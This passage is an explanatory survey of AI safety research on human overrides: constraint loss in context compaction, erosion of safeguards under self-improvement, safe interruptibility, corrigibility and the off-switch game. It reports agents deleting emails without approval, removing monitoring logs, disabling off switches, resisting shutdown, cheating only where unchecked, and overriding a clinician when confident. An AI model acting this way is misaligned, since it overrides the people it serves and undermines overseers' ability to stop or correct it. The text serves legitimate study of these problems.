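An agent can also lose a person's instruction when it summarizes earlier text. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so agents on long tasks periodically replace the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. In an experiment from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and added, "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent waited at first. After compaction, the summary omitted that sentence and described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, and the agent then deleted emails without approval.

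*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that compaction kept an average of only 17 percent of users' constraints on the test suite from that experiment. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real sessions and found that compaction dropped instructions on how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. An override usually belongs to the first group, so compaction tends to remove it while keeping the agent's goal.

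A fairly simple remedy, extracting the constraints in a separate step and pinning them to the new context, preserved most of them. Permissions need similar care, because an agent's notes might shorten "Anna approved a restart for tonight only" to "restarts are approved". *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports losses of this kind in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labeling each stored memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

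### Safeguards that cost too much

Self-improving agents often keep an edit only if it raises their score on a batch of tasks. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studied how this kind of acceptance test affects safeguards. The agents began with four overlapping written rules against using another person's login details. In most of the experiments, the researchers proposed deleting one rule at a time and kept each deletion only if it passed the test.

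Five of six agents ended up unprotected when the test accepted any higher score, but none did when it required a statistically significant improvement. Checking for harm gave little warning, because deleting a safeguard caused new harm in only about 1.6 percent of cases as long as another still worked. The lost safeguards mattered when something else changed, such as the model. One agent that had lost three safeguards misused login details in 2.5 percent of runs with its original model and 57.5 percent with a weaker one.

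The stricter statistical test stopped protecting a safeguard when that safeguard slowed the agent down. In a simulated maintenance service, one rule required the agent to ask an entry's owner before deleting it, so that the owner could refuse. With only three steps per task, an agent following all four rules completed 30 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 100 percent without the rules. The stricter test then accepted 15 of 20 proposals to delete the ask-first rule, because deleting it did improve the score. Testing on larger batches of tasks could make this worse, because it can detect smaller gains. When the safeguard lowered performance by a certain amount, all six agents kept their protection in tests on 20 tasks but lost it in tests on 40.

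The researchers planted most of the deletions, so these results show which deletions pass acceptance tests but are much weaker evidence of how often agents would propose them. When a language model could rewrite the rules to make the agent cheaper to run, it rarely deleted a whole rule but did weaken the checks inside the rules.

### Accident, selection and resistance

An agent can lose a constraint by accident, such as when a summary leaves it out. Selection can also remove a constraint when versions of the agent without it score better. The agent doesn't have to oppose the constraint in either case. An agent resists correction only if it acts to prevent people from correcting it, and does so because of what the correction would do.

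Restoring the constraint helps to show whether it was lost by accident, through selection, or because the agent resisted it. If a careless summary dropped it by accident, it will probably stay in place until another one does the same. If selection removed it, it will tend to disappear again for as long as it lowers the score. An agent that resists the constraint would try to block the restoration, for instance by keeping a hidden copy of its old rules.

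The experiments above show accidents and selection. None tested whether an agent would block a correction it could foresee, so they are not evidence for or against resistance. One ambiguous case, mentioned by So and colleagues, is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself and removed the logging its hallucination detector relied on. The edit looks like evasion, but a search for higher scores could produce it without any aim of escaping oversight.

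### Rules on changes after approval

Approving a device once makes little sense if it will keep changing, so US law lets the FDA approve some changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects it expects. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

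This is a sensible arrangement, but its value for overrides depends on which tests the plan requires. With each update, a learning sedation pump could hold patients closer to their targets while the nurse's valve became less effective. The plan should therefore require tests of the override as well as of accuracy. In its guidance on closed-loop devices, FDA makes no specific recommendations on machine learning and asks manufacturers to discuss such designs with the agency.

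The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and applicable from January 2027, directly addresses machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. The regulation also forbids changes to settings or rules, including changes the machine makes while learning, if they could lead to a hazardous situation. This ban comes closer to protecting the override itself, but the regulation covers physical machinery and its safety components, so it would not apply to an agent that only manages a web server.

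### Keeping the override out of reach

The safest design puts the override where the system cannot modify it. A pump would have a switch that its learning algorithm cannot adjust, and an agent would have no permission to edit the rules, logs and access controls that people use to correct it. In a study by So and colleagues, freezing the safety text preserved the overlapping safeguards. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a coding agent that rewrites itself inside isolated containers that have no network access and can only read the host's files.

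Even an override that is protected from edits can fail, because the system around it can change. The nurse's valve stayed as its maker built it while the controller learned to cancel its effect. Somebody therefore has to test the override again after every change, including changes outside the system.

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why old test results are unreliable. In the study, agents rewrote programs that check whether a user has permission to act. Some of the rewritten programs saved time by storing the answer and checking again only when the user's access token changed. These programs passed every initial test. The researchers then added a way to withdraw permission without changing the token, and some programs kept acting after permission was withdrawn. In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept using an unsafe program because of that program's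 old scores, even though its archive contained a correct one. Retesting the stored programs under the new conditions fixed all 22 runs on the original tests, but a separate set of tests still found three unsafe programs.

Finding a failure also doesn't stop it. In another of their experiments, the current program and every proposed replacement sometimes all failed. A rule that kept the current program in such cases left an unsafe program running every time. A better rule returns to an earlier version that passes the current tests, or pauses if none does. For a patient who depends on a drug, pausing would have to mean delivering it at a safe rate chosen in advance.

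A controller that adjusts itself every few seconds changes too often for a person to retest it each time. Engineers can limit how far its parameters can change and test the override at those limits, or let the controller learn in batches and test each batch before use. They should also repeat the override in testing for as many nights as the controller needs to learn the pattern, since the nurse's cut worked, at least briefly, on the first night.

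## Interruptibility: learning neither to avoid nor to seek a stop

The pump that learned to cancel the nurse's ten o'clock cut was only correcting an error in advance. A stronger incentive arises in *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. The program usually loses reward when people stop it in the middle of a task, so after enough stops it can learn to prevent them.

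*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. The designers want it to carry boxes. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it gets no reward for the trip. This lowers the average reward for going outside to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors and sort because it treats the human interventions as part of its task.

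A *safely interruptible* agent learns neither to avoid a stop nor to seek one. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) points out that if shutdown brings a total reward of 0, an agent that expects to lose reward by carrying on does better by getting itself shut down, so it can learn to seek a stop.

Newspapers called the 2016 work Google's "big red button", but El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) observe in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that installing a kill switch is not the hard part. The 2016 theorem covers only how interruptions affect what an agent learns, but "interruptibility" has since taken on a broader meaning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it to mean that operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and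 that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so.

### A switch worth disabling

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching a goal. On the direct route, people stop it half the time, and a stopped agent receives nothing, so this route yields 5 on average. The agent can also take a detour to disable its off switch. The detour reduces the reward by 2, but the agent then always reaches the goal, so this route yields 8. An agent that learns from its average reward will disable the switch.

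The result depends on how often people use the switch. If they stopped the agent only one time in ten, the direct route would be worth 9, and the agent would do better to leave the switch alone. Disabling it becomes the better option once they stop the agent more than one time in five. An agent could therefore leave the switch alone throughout a test period with few stops, then learn to disable it during a month with many, when people need it most.

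One possible fix, which Armstrong proposed in 2015, is to compensate the agent for each stop. If a stopped agent receives 10, the direct route is worth 10 again. But if it receives 12, it gets more by being stopped than by reaching the goal, so it has a reason to provoke stops.

Orseau and Armstrong have the agent learn the value of each route as though no more interruptions would occur. The direct route is then worth 10 and the detour 8, so the agent has no incentive to disable the switch, however often people use it.

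### The signal, the interruption policy and theta

Orseau and Armstrong describe an interruption with three parts. The *interruption signal*, *I*, indicates whether the agent should be interrupted, for example because an operator has pressed a button or the robot is near a cliff. The *interruption policy*, π_INT, determines what the agent does during the interruption, such as standing still or backing away from the cliff. *Theta*, θ, is the probability that the agent obeys the signal. If π is the agent's own policy, the probability that it takes action *a* is

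θ·*I*·π_INT(*a*) + (1 − θ·*I*)·π(*a*)

When the signal is on (*I* = 1) and θ is 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy nine times in ten and its own policy otherwise. θ is a setting inside the agent that applies after somebody presses the button, not the probability that somebody presses it.

The button is deliberately designed to do nothing some of the time because the agent has to try things in order to learn. If people stopped the robot every time it entered the corridor, it would never find out what was beyond it and couldn't learn the best route. Keeping θ below 1 during learning guarantees some uninterrupted visits, but θ also has to approach 1 over time so that the agent eventually obeys practically every press.

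Formally, an agent's own policy is safely interruptible if, for every possible signal and every interruption policy, some schedule of θ approaching 1 lets the agent's policy become optimal for the task without interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong compare the agent's policy with the optimal one from the situations the interrupted agent reaches, since interruptions may have taken it somewhere it would not have gone by itself.

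One schedule that works in the proofs is θ = 1 − 1/log *t*, where *t* is the number of steps so far. After a million steps, θ is about 0.93, so the agent would still ignore about 7 presses in 100, which is far too many for an emergency stop. The schedule allows these ignored presses because it has to work even if the button is always pressed in some situations. If people press the button only some of the time in each situation, the agent gets its uninterrupted visits anyway, and designers could probably set θ to 1 from the start. Where people always need to stop the agent, such as at the edge of a cliff, it seems better for the agent to obey every press, even if it never learns the best way to behave there.

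### Why Q-learning has the property and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and Sarsa are standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Both keep a table of estimates, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, they move the estimate toward a target that combines the reward just received, *r*, with an estimate for the next situation, *s*′. As before, γ gives later rewards less weight.

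- Q-learning's target: *r* + γ·max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), using the best action available next
- Sarsa's target: *r* + γ·*Q*(*s*′, *a*′), using the action the agent actually takes next

In the example, if γ is 1 and an interruption makes the agent stand still in the corridor, both algorithms learn that walking on from the corridor is worth 10 and standing still is worth 0. They differ in how they value the step into the corridor. Q-learning uses the value of the better action, so it values the direct route at 10 even though the agent stood still on half its visits. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent took next, so its estimate averages 5.

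Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that standard Sarsa isn't. They also propose a simple fix, Safe Sarsa, which computes the target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption forces the agent to take a different one.

| Learning method | Direct route | Disabling the switch | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 8 | Leave the switch alone |
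| Standard Sarsa | 5 | 8 | Disable the switch |
| Safe Sarsa | 10 | 8 | Leave the switch alone |
| Q-learning that records the wrong action | 5 | 8 | Disable the switch |

The last row shows how a small programming choice can remove the property. Suppose the agent chose to walk on, the interruption made it stand still, and the program recorded "walked on, earned 0". The estimate for walking on would then fall to 5, and Q-learning would disable the switch as well. To prevent this, the program has to record the action the agent carried out rather than the one it chose.

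For the same reason, the theorem doesn't cover an override that acts outside the agent. The nurse's valve changed the effect of the pump's command but not the command itself, so a pump that used Q-learning could still learn to compensate for the valve. For the theorem to apply, she would need a control that replaces the pump's command and a record of the replacement.

An agent can learn to avoid interruptions even if it can't disable the switch. In Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample, the agent can stay in one place and earn 0.9 per step, or take a path that earns 1 per step but passes through a place where interruptions reduce its reward. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, staying put is worth 1.8 and the path is worth 2 without interruptions. If the interruption probability θ is at least one half, the path is worth at most 1.75, so a Sarsa agent learns to stay where nobody can interrupt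 it.

Whether an algorithm ignores interruptions depends on whether the quantity it maximizes includes their effect. Later accounts often attribute the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to Q-learning being *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn about a policy other than the one it follows, while Sarsa is *on-policy*. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this is not the deciding factor, since its "virtual" Sarsa, which uses the same repair as Safe Sarsa, is on-policy and still ignores interruptions.

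### The off-switch gridworld

Leike and colleagues tested this in 2017 in a small simulated warehouse, laid out as a grid of cells. The agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 point at every step. The path to the goal went through a narrow corridor with an interruption cell, which had a 50 percent chance of holding the agent there until the episode ended. The agent could disable the interruption by taking a longer route over a button.

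*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) reports that the direct route scores 42 if nothing interrupts it and the route over the button scores 38. In the original test, an interrupted agent kept losing 1 point per step until step 100. The direct route therefore averaged about −29, so the agent had a very strong incentive to press the button. A separate safety score, which the agent never saw, counted only the uninterrupted episodes. Pressing the button lowered that score by 4.

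The researchers trained two kinds of agent for a million steps each. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly toward higher reward, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, did not. This matched the theory, but only after they changed Rainbow's code so that it learned from the action carried out rather than the one it proposed. They also discarded the worst quarter of training runs because A2C was unstable, so the results don't show how reliably either algorithm behaves.

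The same experiments showed a drawback of ignoring overrides. In another gridworld, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions became random. Rainbow drank it because Q-learning estimated future reward as though the agent could still walk straight to the goal. With a Sarsa update, Rainbow learned to avoid the whisky.

Langlois and Everitt ran four algorithms in both environments, using a smaller grid to make learning easier. One was an evolution strategy, which tries whole policies and favors the ones that get the most reward.

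| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Standard Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm got both right, because each one either accounted for all changes to its actions or ignored them all. A designer can sometimes get around this by specifying which changes the algorithm should count. For instance, if the program records the action the agent intended after drinking, even Q-learning will learn that whisky is bad for it. But somebody has to decide beforehand which changes are overrides and which are damage.

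Langlois and Everitt also built an environment in which a supervisor checks an agent before letting it act. The agent could do a task in simulation or in reality, and could do it honestly or exploit a flaw for one extra point. When the agent chose reality, the supervisor first simulated its behavior and aborted the task if the simulated agent cheated. Q-learning cheated in both places, and the supervisor caught it every time. Standard Sarsa chose to work in the simulation, which the supervisor didn't check. The evolution strategy behaved honestly in simulation and cheated in reality, which earned it the most. Each algorithm learned the same behavior in all 100 training runs. An agent that ignores overrides may therefore be easier to correct, because it doesn't learn to hide the behavior that triggers them.

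### Several agents learning together

El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam is in the front car and sometimes takes over to brake. Bob is in the car behind and never intervenes. Adam's braking slows both cars, which reduces their reward, but he doesn't brake when Bob's car is very close because he fears a collision. So Bob's car learns to follow too closely. Adam's brake still works, but he no longer dares to use it. This resembles an altered will, except that the system has changed the danger rather than his judgment, and his fear is reasonable.

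Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm wouldn't solve the problem, because Bob's car learns from interruptions to Adam's. The original definition also compares an agent with the best policy for its task, but when several agents are learning, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define *dynamic safe interruptibility*, which sets two conditions on the learning process itself. Interruptions must not prevent the agents from trying every action in every situation. Given the situation, the action and the agents' current estimates, how those estimates change must not depend on the probability of interruption.

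They prove that agents have this property if each one sees what all the others did and learns by a rule such as Q-learning. Agents that see only their own actions don't have it. For example, suppose two agents earn a point whenever they choose the same action, and interruptions often force the second agent to choose action 1. The first agent will learn that action 0 rarely earns a point, but it can't tell that interruptions are the reason.

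The proposed remedy is to signal every agent when any of them is interrupted, so that they can all leave that step out of their learning. This can distort what they learn if people interrupt in response to results. If an operator marked every fall into a ditch as an interruption, the agents would learn from data with no falls and treat the ditch as harmless. The proof excludes this case by assuming that an interruption depends on the situation and the action, not on what happens next. This is a strong assumption, because real operators often react to what has just happened.

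The paper is purely theoretical. A reviewer for NIPS, a machine learning conference, suggested adding experiments and asked what would happen if agents shared what they had learned about interruptions. That question matters more now because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face communicated across runs that were supposed to be separate.

### Language models in the same grid

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the gridworlds into text and gave them to four language models. The prompt showed the grid and the available actions but did not state the goal. In the off-switch grid, where a perfect safety score is about 40, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41 and GPT-5-mini scored −18.

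Both scores are misleading. Qwen's reasoning showed that it walked into the interruption cell because it mistook the cell for an object to collect. GPT-5-mini's low scores probably reflect many episodes in which it failed to reach the goal, rather than resistance to interruption, because a model that pressed the button and went on to the goal would have scored about 38.

In Gallego's test on the same grid, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a description of how the grid worked, with no mention of safety, and took the longer route over the button. In another version, the model learned to take the direct route after it received a one-bit warning whenever it did something dangerous and wrote itself rules between rounds. Gemini 3 Flash rarely pressed the button with or without warnings, but it often did poorly at the task.

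Claude's new behavior does not amount to indifference to interruptions. The rules it wrote effectively ban only one cell of the grid, so they might not stop it from disabling the mechanism another way. The warnings also came from a program that already had the information that the button was off limits.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites more realistic experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, in which some advanced models also interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task.

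These tests show how finished models respond to a stop, but not whether stopping a model during training would teach it to avoid stops, which is what the theorem is about. Çağatan and Zhao did train smaller models with reinforcement learning, but in other gridworlds. The theorem is also little reassurance about language models, because developers usually train them with methods that adjust the policy directly, as A2C does. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

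### What the theorem leaves out

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every situation infinitely often. A robot that falls off a cliff can't go back and try again, and a drug pump can't safely try every dose. Even in a simulation, the usual method of occasionally acting at random may not be enough, because the override can replace the random actions too.

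In "safely interruptible", "safely" describes how the agent learns, not whether stopping it is safe. The definition has to hold for every interruption policy, including bad ones, so an agent can be safely interruptible even if pressing its stop button cuts off a drug that the patient needs. Choosing a safe state for the system to stop in is a separate design problem.

Agents that plan ahead pose a further difficulty. Orseau and Armstrong extend a weaker form of their result to an idealized planner that no real computer could run, in any computable world without randomness. This planner plans the best actions as if it will always be able to follow its own policy. The result does not cover an agent that predicts when people will press the button and includes the lost reward in its plans. Such an agent would make the same calculation as the agent in the corridor, possibly before anyone had ever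 stopped it.

An agent is also sometimes wrong to ignore future stops. If engineers shut a server down every night at two, an agent that ignores the shutdown may start a three-hour job at one. Orseau and Armstrong want an agent to prepare for a scheduled stop without resisting it, and suggest this may need a completely different solution.

Finally, they assume that the designers have given the agent the right reward. In that case a stop contains no information about the agent's goal, and the agent loses nothing by not learning from it. But people often stop a machine because it is doing the wrong thing. If a patient presses the button every time the pump raises the dose, a safely interruptible pump will obey each press and go on learning that raising the dose is right.

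## Why an agent would accept being stopped

If a patient stopped her pump every time the dose increased, a clinician would soon suspect that the dose was wrong. A safely interruptible pump never makes that inference. An agent that could make it would have its own reason to let people stop it, because each stop would be evidence of what they want.

### What corrigibility requires

*Corrigibility* is an agent's disposition to accept correction, including shutdown and changes to its goals. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply the term to an AI system that goes along with any intervention its creators consider a correction, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four conditions. A corrigible agent should:

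1. tolerate or help with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
2. not try to deceive or manipulate them;
3. tend to repair shutdown buttons and other safety measures that break; and
4. keep the programmers able to correct it or shut it down as it develops.

An ordinary infusion pump doesn't resist when a nurse switches it off, because only its power supply responds to the switch. But the pump won't repair a broken stop button. An agent would do so only if it had a reason to keep the button working, and giving it that reason is harder than designing it not to resist.

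The definition also refers only to the system's creators. A pump that accepted every software update from its manufacturer but ignored the nurse and the patient would still count as corrigible. Anyone who promises a corrigible medical device should specify whose corrections it accepts.

### Paying the agent to be indifferent

The idea of compensating an agent for being stopped dates back at least to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010). Armstrong imagined a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at any hint of defection. The AI would then have a reason to take control of the detonator or the person, so he proposed making it indifferent to the detonation.

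Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the design as a combination of two utility functions, with a switch that changes which one the agent pursues. The agent should want neither to prevent anyone from using the switch nor to cause them to use it. It should also want to keep the switch working, even if it can modify itself.

The agent in the earlier example earned 10 whether it reached its goal or was stopped, so it had no reason to disable its switch. Now suppose the switch breaks, and repairing it would lower the agent's score by 1. The agent scores 10 if it ignores the fault and 9 if it repairs the switch, whether or not anyone uses the switch later. The bonus removed the agent's reason to disable the switch but gave it no reason to keep the switch working. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) reports that Soares and colleagues proved a similar result: their indifferent agent won't accept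 even the smallest loss to preserve the shutdown behavior in its successors.

The bonus can also give the agent a reason to cause a stop. Suppose a treatment scores 10 when it goes well and 2 when it goes badly, each half the time, and the bonus raises a stopped agent's score to the average of the cases in which nobody presses the button. If the presses are unrelated to how the treatment goes, that average is 6. But if the agent gets someone to press the button in exactly the bad cases, the remaining cases average 10, and the bonus raises the stopped cases to 10 too. The agent's average score rises from 6 to 10 without anyone being treated better. Clark describes this kind of incentive as managing the news. Soares and colleagues reported that no proposal had yet met all their conditions.

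### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) gives an agent a reason to want an off switch. The agent aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can act without asking, which includes disabling the switch, it can switch itself off, or it can defer by announcing its plan and letting the person allow or stop it.

Suppose the agent is considering a higher dose, which is worth +10 to the patient with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. A perfect judge would allow the dose whenever it helps and stop the agent whenever it harms. The three options are worth:

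- Acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching off: 0
- Deferring to the perfect judge: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is worth 6 points more than the next best option, so the agent would give up as many as 6 points to keep the switch working. Unlike the indifferent agent, it would repair the switch even if doing so lowered its score by 1 point.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the other two options, however confident the agent is. It is strictly better if the agent assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The same reasoning shows that free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

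The proof works only if the person's choice depends on whether the dose helps. If she stopped the agent at random half the time, deferring would be worth −1, and the agent would do better to switch itself off. In general, when stops are random, the value of deferring is a weighted average of the values of acting and switching off, so it can't exceed the better of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a stop to a lightning strike. An ordinary control loop treats every intervention as a disturbance that carries no information about the right target.

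### How confidence removes the reason to defer

Real judges make mistakes. Suppose the clinician errs 30 percent of the time, whether the dose would help or harm. Deferring to her is then worth

0.6 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.3 × (−20) = 1.8

which is still better than acting or switching off. But suppose the agent becomes 99 percent sure that the dose helps. Acting is now worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−20) = 9.7, and deferring to the same clinician is worth

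0.99 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.01 × 0.3 × (−20) = 6.87

so the agent overrides her. She is as reliable as before. To be worth deferring to now, she would have to err less than 2 percent of the time.

| Agent's confidence that the dose helps | Acting | Deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring to a judge who errs 30% of the time | Best option with the fallible judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −8 | 4 | −0.8 | Switch off |
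| 60% | −2 | 6 | 1.8 | Defer |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 4.4 | Defer |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 5.7 | Act |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 6.87 | Act |

With these payoffs, the agent defers to the fallible judge only when the agent's confidence is between about 46 and 82 percent. Even with a perfect judge, the switch is worth only 0.2 to an agent that is 99 percent confident, so the agent would no longer give up a payoff of 1 to repair it.

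The calculation uses the agent's own confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. If the dose actually helps only 60 percent of the time, the overconfident agent expects 9.7 but gives the patient an average of −2, compared with 1.8 if it had deferred. Uncertainty gives an agent the least reason to accept being stopped when it is confidently wrong, which is when people most need to stop it.

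If the agent's confidence is justified, overriding the clinician improves the average outcome. But the game's payoffs include only the effects of the dose. They leave out a patient's refusal, as does the earlier argument that a machine may continue because it predicts best. Designers could penalize the agent for bypassing a person, but the penalty would have to exceed 2.83 in this example and be larger when the stakes are higher.

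The conclusion holds under a more realistic model of human error used by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With one setting of this model, the clinician wrongly stops the helpful dose 27 percent of the time and wrongly allows the harmful one 12 percent of the time. Deferring is then worth 3.4 to an agent that is 60 percent confident and 7.2 to one that is 99 percent confident, so the confident agent still overrides her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

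Sometimes the agent should override the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. They add that this clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. The sedated man who says "stop" is a harder case. The decision would depend on the agent's estimate of his reliability, which should not come from the system he is objecting to.

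### When obeying costs value

Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell question whether an agent should follow every instruction. As Clark summarizes their argument, people make mistakes, so an agent that works out what a person really wants can serve her better than one that follows her literal orders.

Suppose a patient has answered the same question about her dose nine times, with a 30 percent chance of error each time. An agent that obeys her latest answer does what she wants 70 percent of the time. One that follows the majority of her nine answers does so about 90 percent of the time.

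The higher figure holds only if her errors are independent and her wishes haven't changed. If she has just changed her mind, only her ninth answer is correct, but the agent will treat it as an error and outvote it with the other eight. A sensible compromise is for the agent to use her past answers to decide what to suggest, and her latest refusal to decide whether to continue.

The agent may also know something that the person doesn't. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) cites Garber and colleagues' study of an off-switch game with partial information for the point that a stop request then doesn't necessarily mean shutting down is best. Suppose the agent has a laboratory result that shows whether the higher dose will help, while the clinician knows only the 60–40 odds. She would refuse every increase because an increase is worth −2 on average, so deferring to her is worth 0. An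 agent that acts when the result is favorable and switches off otherwise expects 6, so it would bypass the clinician even though her refusal is rational.

The agent can show the clinician the result, which works if she has time to read it and good reason to trust it. But she may also have private information, such as having just seen the patient vomit, that the agent won't get unless it asks. Clark notes that, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized, an agent with another source for the same information may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide, instead of asking her.

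An agent can also underestimate the person. Suppose it is 90 percent sure that the dose helps and believes the clinician errs 30 percent of the time, when her actual error rate is 5 percent. It expects 7 from acting and 5.7 from deferring, so it acts. At her actual error rate, deferring would have been worth 8.45. Clark cites an analysis by Carey showing that wrong beliefs about a person's values or rationality can leave an agent incorrigible even in a framework designed to make it defer. Hospitals can measure clinicians' error rates, which is better than letting the agent guess, but no measurement will cover every situation.

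### An agent that sees no value in correction

Clark treats human override as a separate loss. If *v* is the probability that people intervene and *L* is the average loss when they do, the agent's expected result falls by *d* = *v* × *L*. A 10 percent chance of losing 10 points lowers the agent's expected result by 1 point, whatever its goal is. The agent would therefore do better, by its own measure, if people intervened less often.

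This is an argument about incentives rather than a design for a safe agent. It assumes the agent is what Clark calls *settled*, meaning it doesn't expect interventions to teach it anything about its goal or to catch its mistakes. An agent can be certain of its goal and still not be settled, because it may expect overseers to catch its mistakes. Suppose it makes an error that loses it 20 points in 5 percent of its tasks, and overseers catch half of these errors. Oversight then saves it 0.5 points per task on average, so it has a reason to keep the overseers as long as their mistaken interventions lose it less than that. This second reason to defer doesn't require any doubt about what people want, but it also weakens as the agent becomes more confident in its own competence.

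Clark argues that a benevolent goal doesn't solve the problem unless it includes people's informed control over the agent. A pump that aims only at a patient's health has no reason to harm her, but it also has no reason to value her ability to refuse.

Clark tested whether AI models could reach the conclusion themselves by giving eight language models the premises and asking what followed. In the main experiment, six of the eight concluded in most of their answers that such an agent has a reason to reduce the chance or impact of intervention. This shows that models can follow the argument, but not that they would act on it. The result also relies on a single AI model, which scored all the answers. Clark also conjectures that settled agents are the default, but concedes that current evidence is against this.

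### Having no preference about when to stop

As Thorstad explains, Elliott Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His approach doesn't require the agent to be uncertain. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

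*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes building an agent whose final goal is to shut down. If the agent gets access to its own off button, it will press it, which also warns people that it has found a way out of their control. Soares and colleagues objected that such an agent has an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein considers this less serious than it seems. But an agent with this goal would be a poor choice for controlling a pump that keeps a patient's blood pressure up.

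Thornley's own proposal is to give the agent no preference either way. The agent prefers one trajectory (a complete course of events) to another only if both have the same length. Suppose a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 3. The agent has no preference between them. If the long run instead yields 4 coins, the agent prefers it to the 3-coin long run but still has no preference between it and the short run. If the agent were indifferent between the original two runs, the extra coin would make it choose the long run. Preferences with gaps like these are called *incomplete*.

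Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026) that trained agents this way in gridworlds. The agents collected coins and could press a button that delayed their shutdown. The training reward encouraged them to choose randomly between short and long runs and to collect as many coins as possible within each. The researchers measured randomness with

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*)

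where Pr(*l*) is the probability that a run has length *l*. With two possible lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores 0.47. A second measure, Usefulness, compared the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The trained agents did nearly as well as possible on both.

Thorstad objects that this approach sacrifices too much performance. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long run, which the agent gets by pressing a button, offers 100. An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets 100 coins, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5. Both agents have perfect Usefulness. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

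Part of this loss is intentional, since the ordinary agent gets its extra coins by delaying its own shutdown. The objection is stronger when the job requires the agent to keep running. A warehouse robot with no preference about how long it runs might have no reason to recharge its battery. It would also have no reason to spend effort repairing its stop button, a weakness the proposal shares with utility indifference.

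Hudson raises a different problem, which is that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as though survival were guaranteed. It could therefore keep preparing for a future that the command has made very unlikely, which falls short of fully accepting correction.

### Scoring the agent as if it had refused

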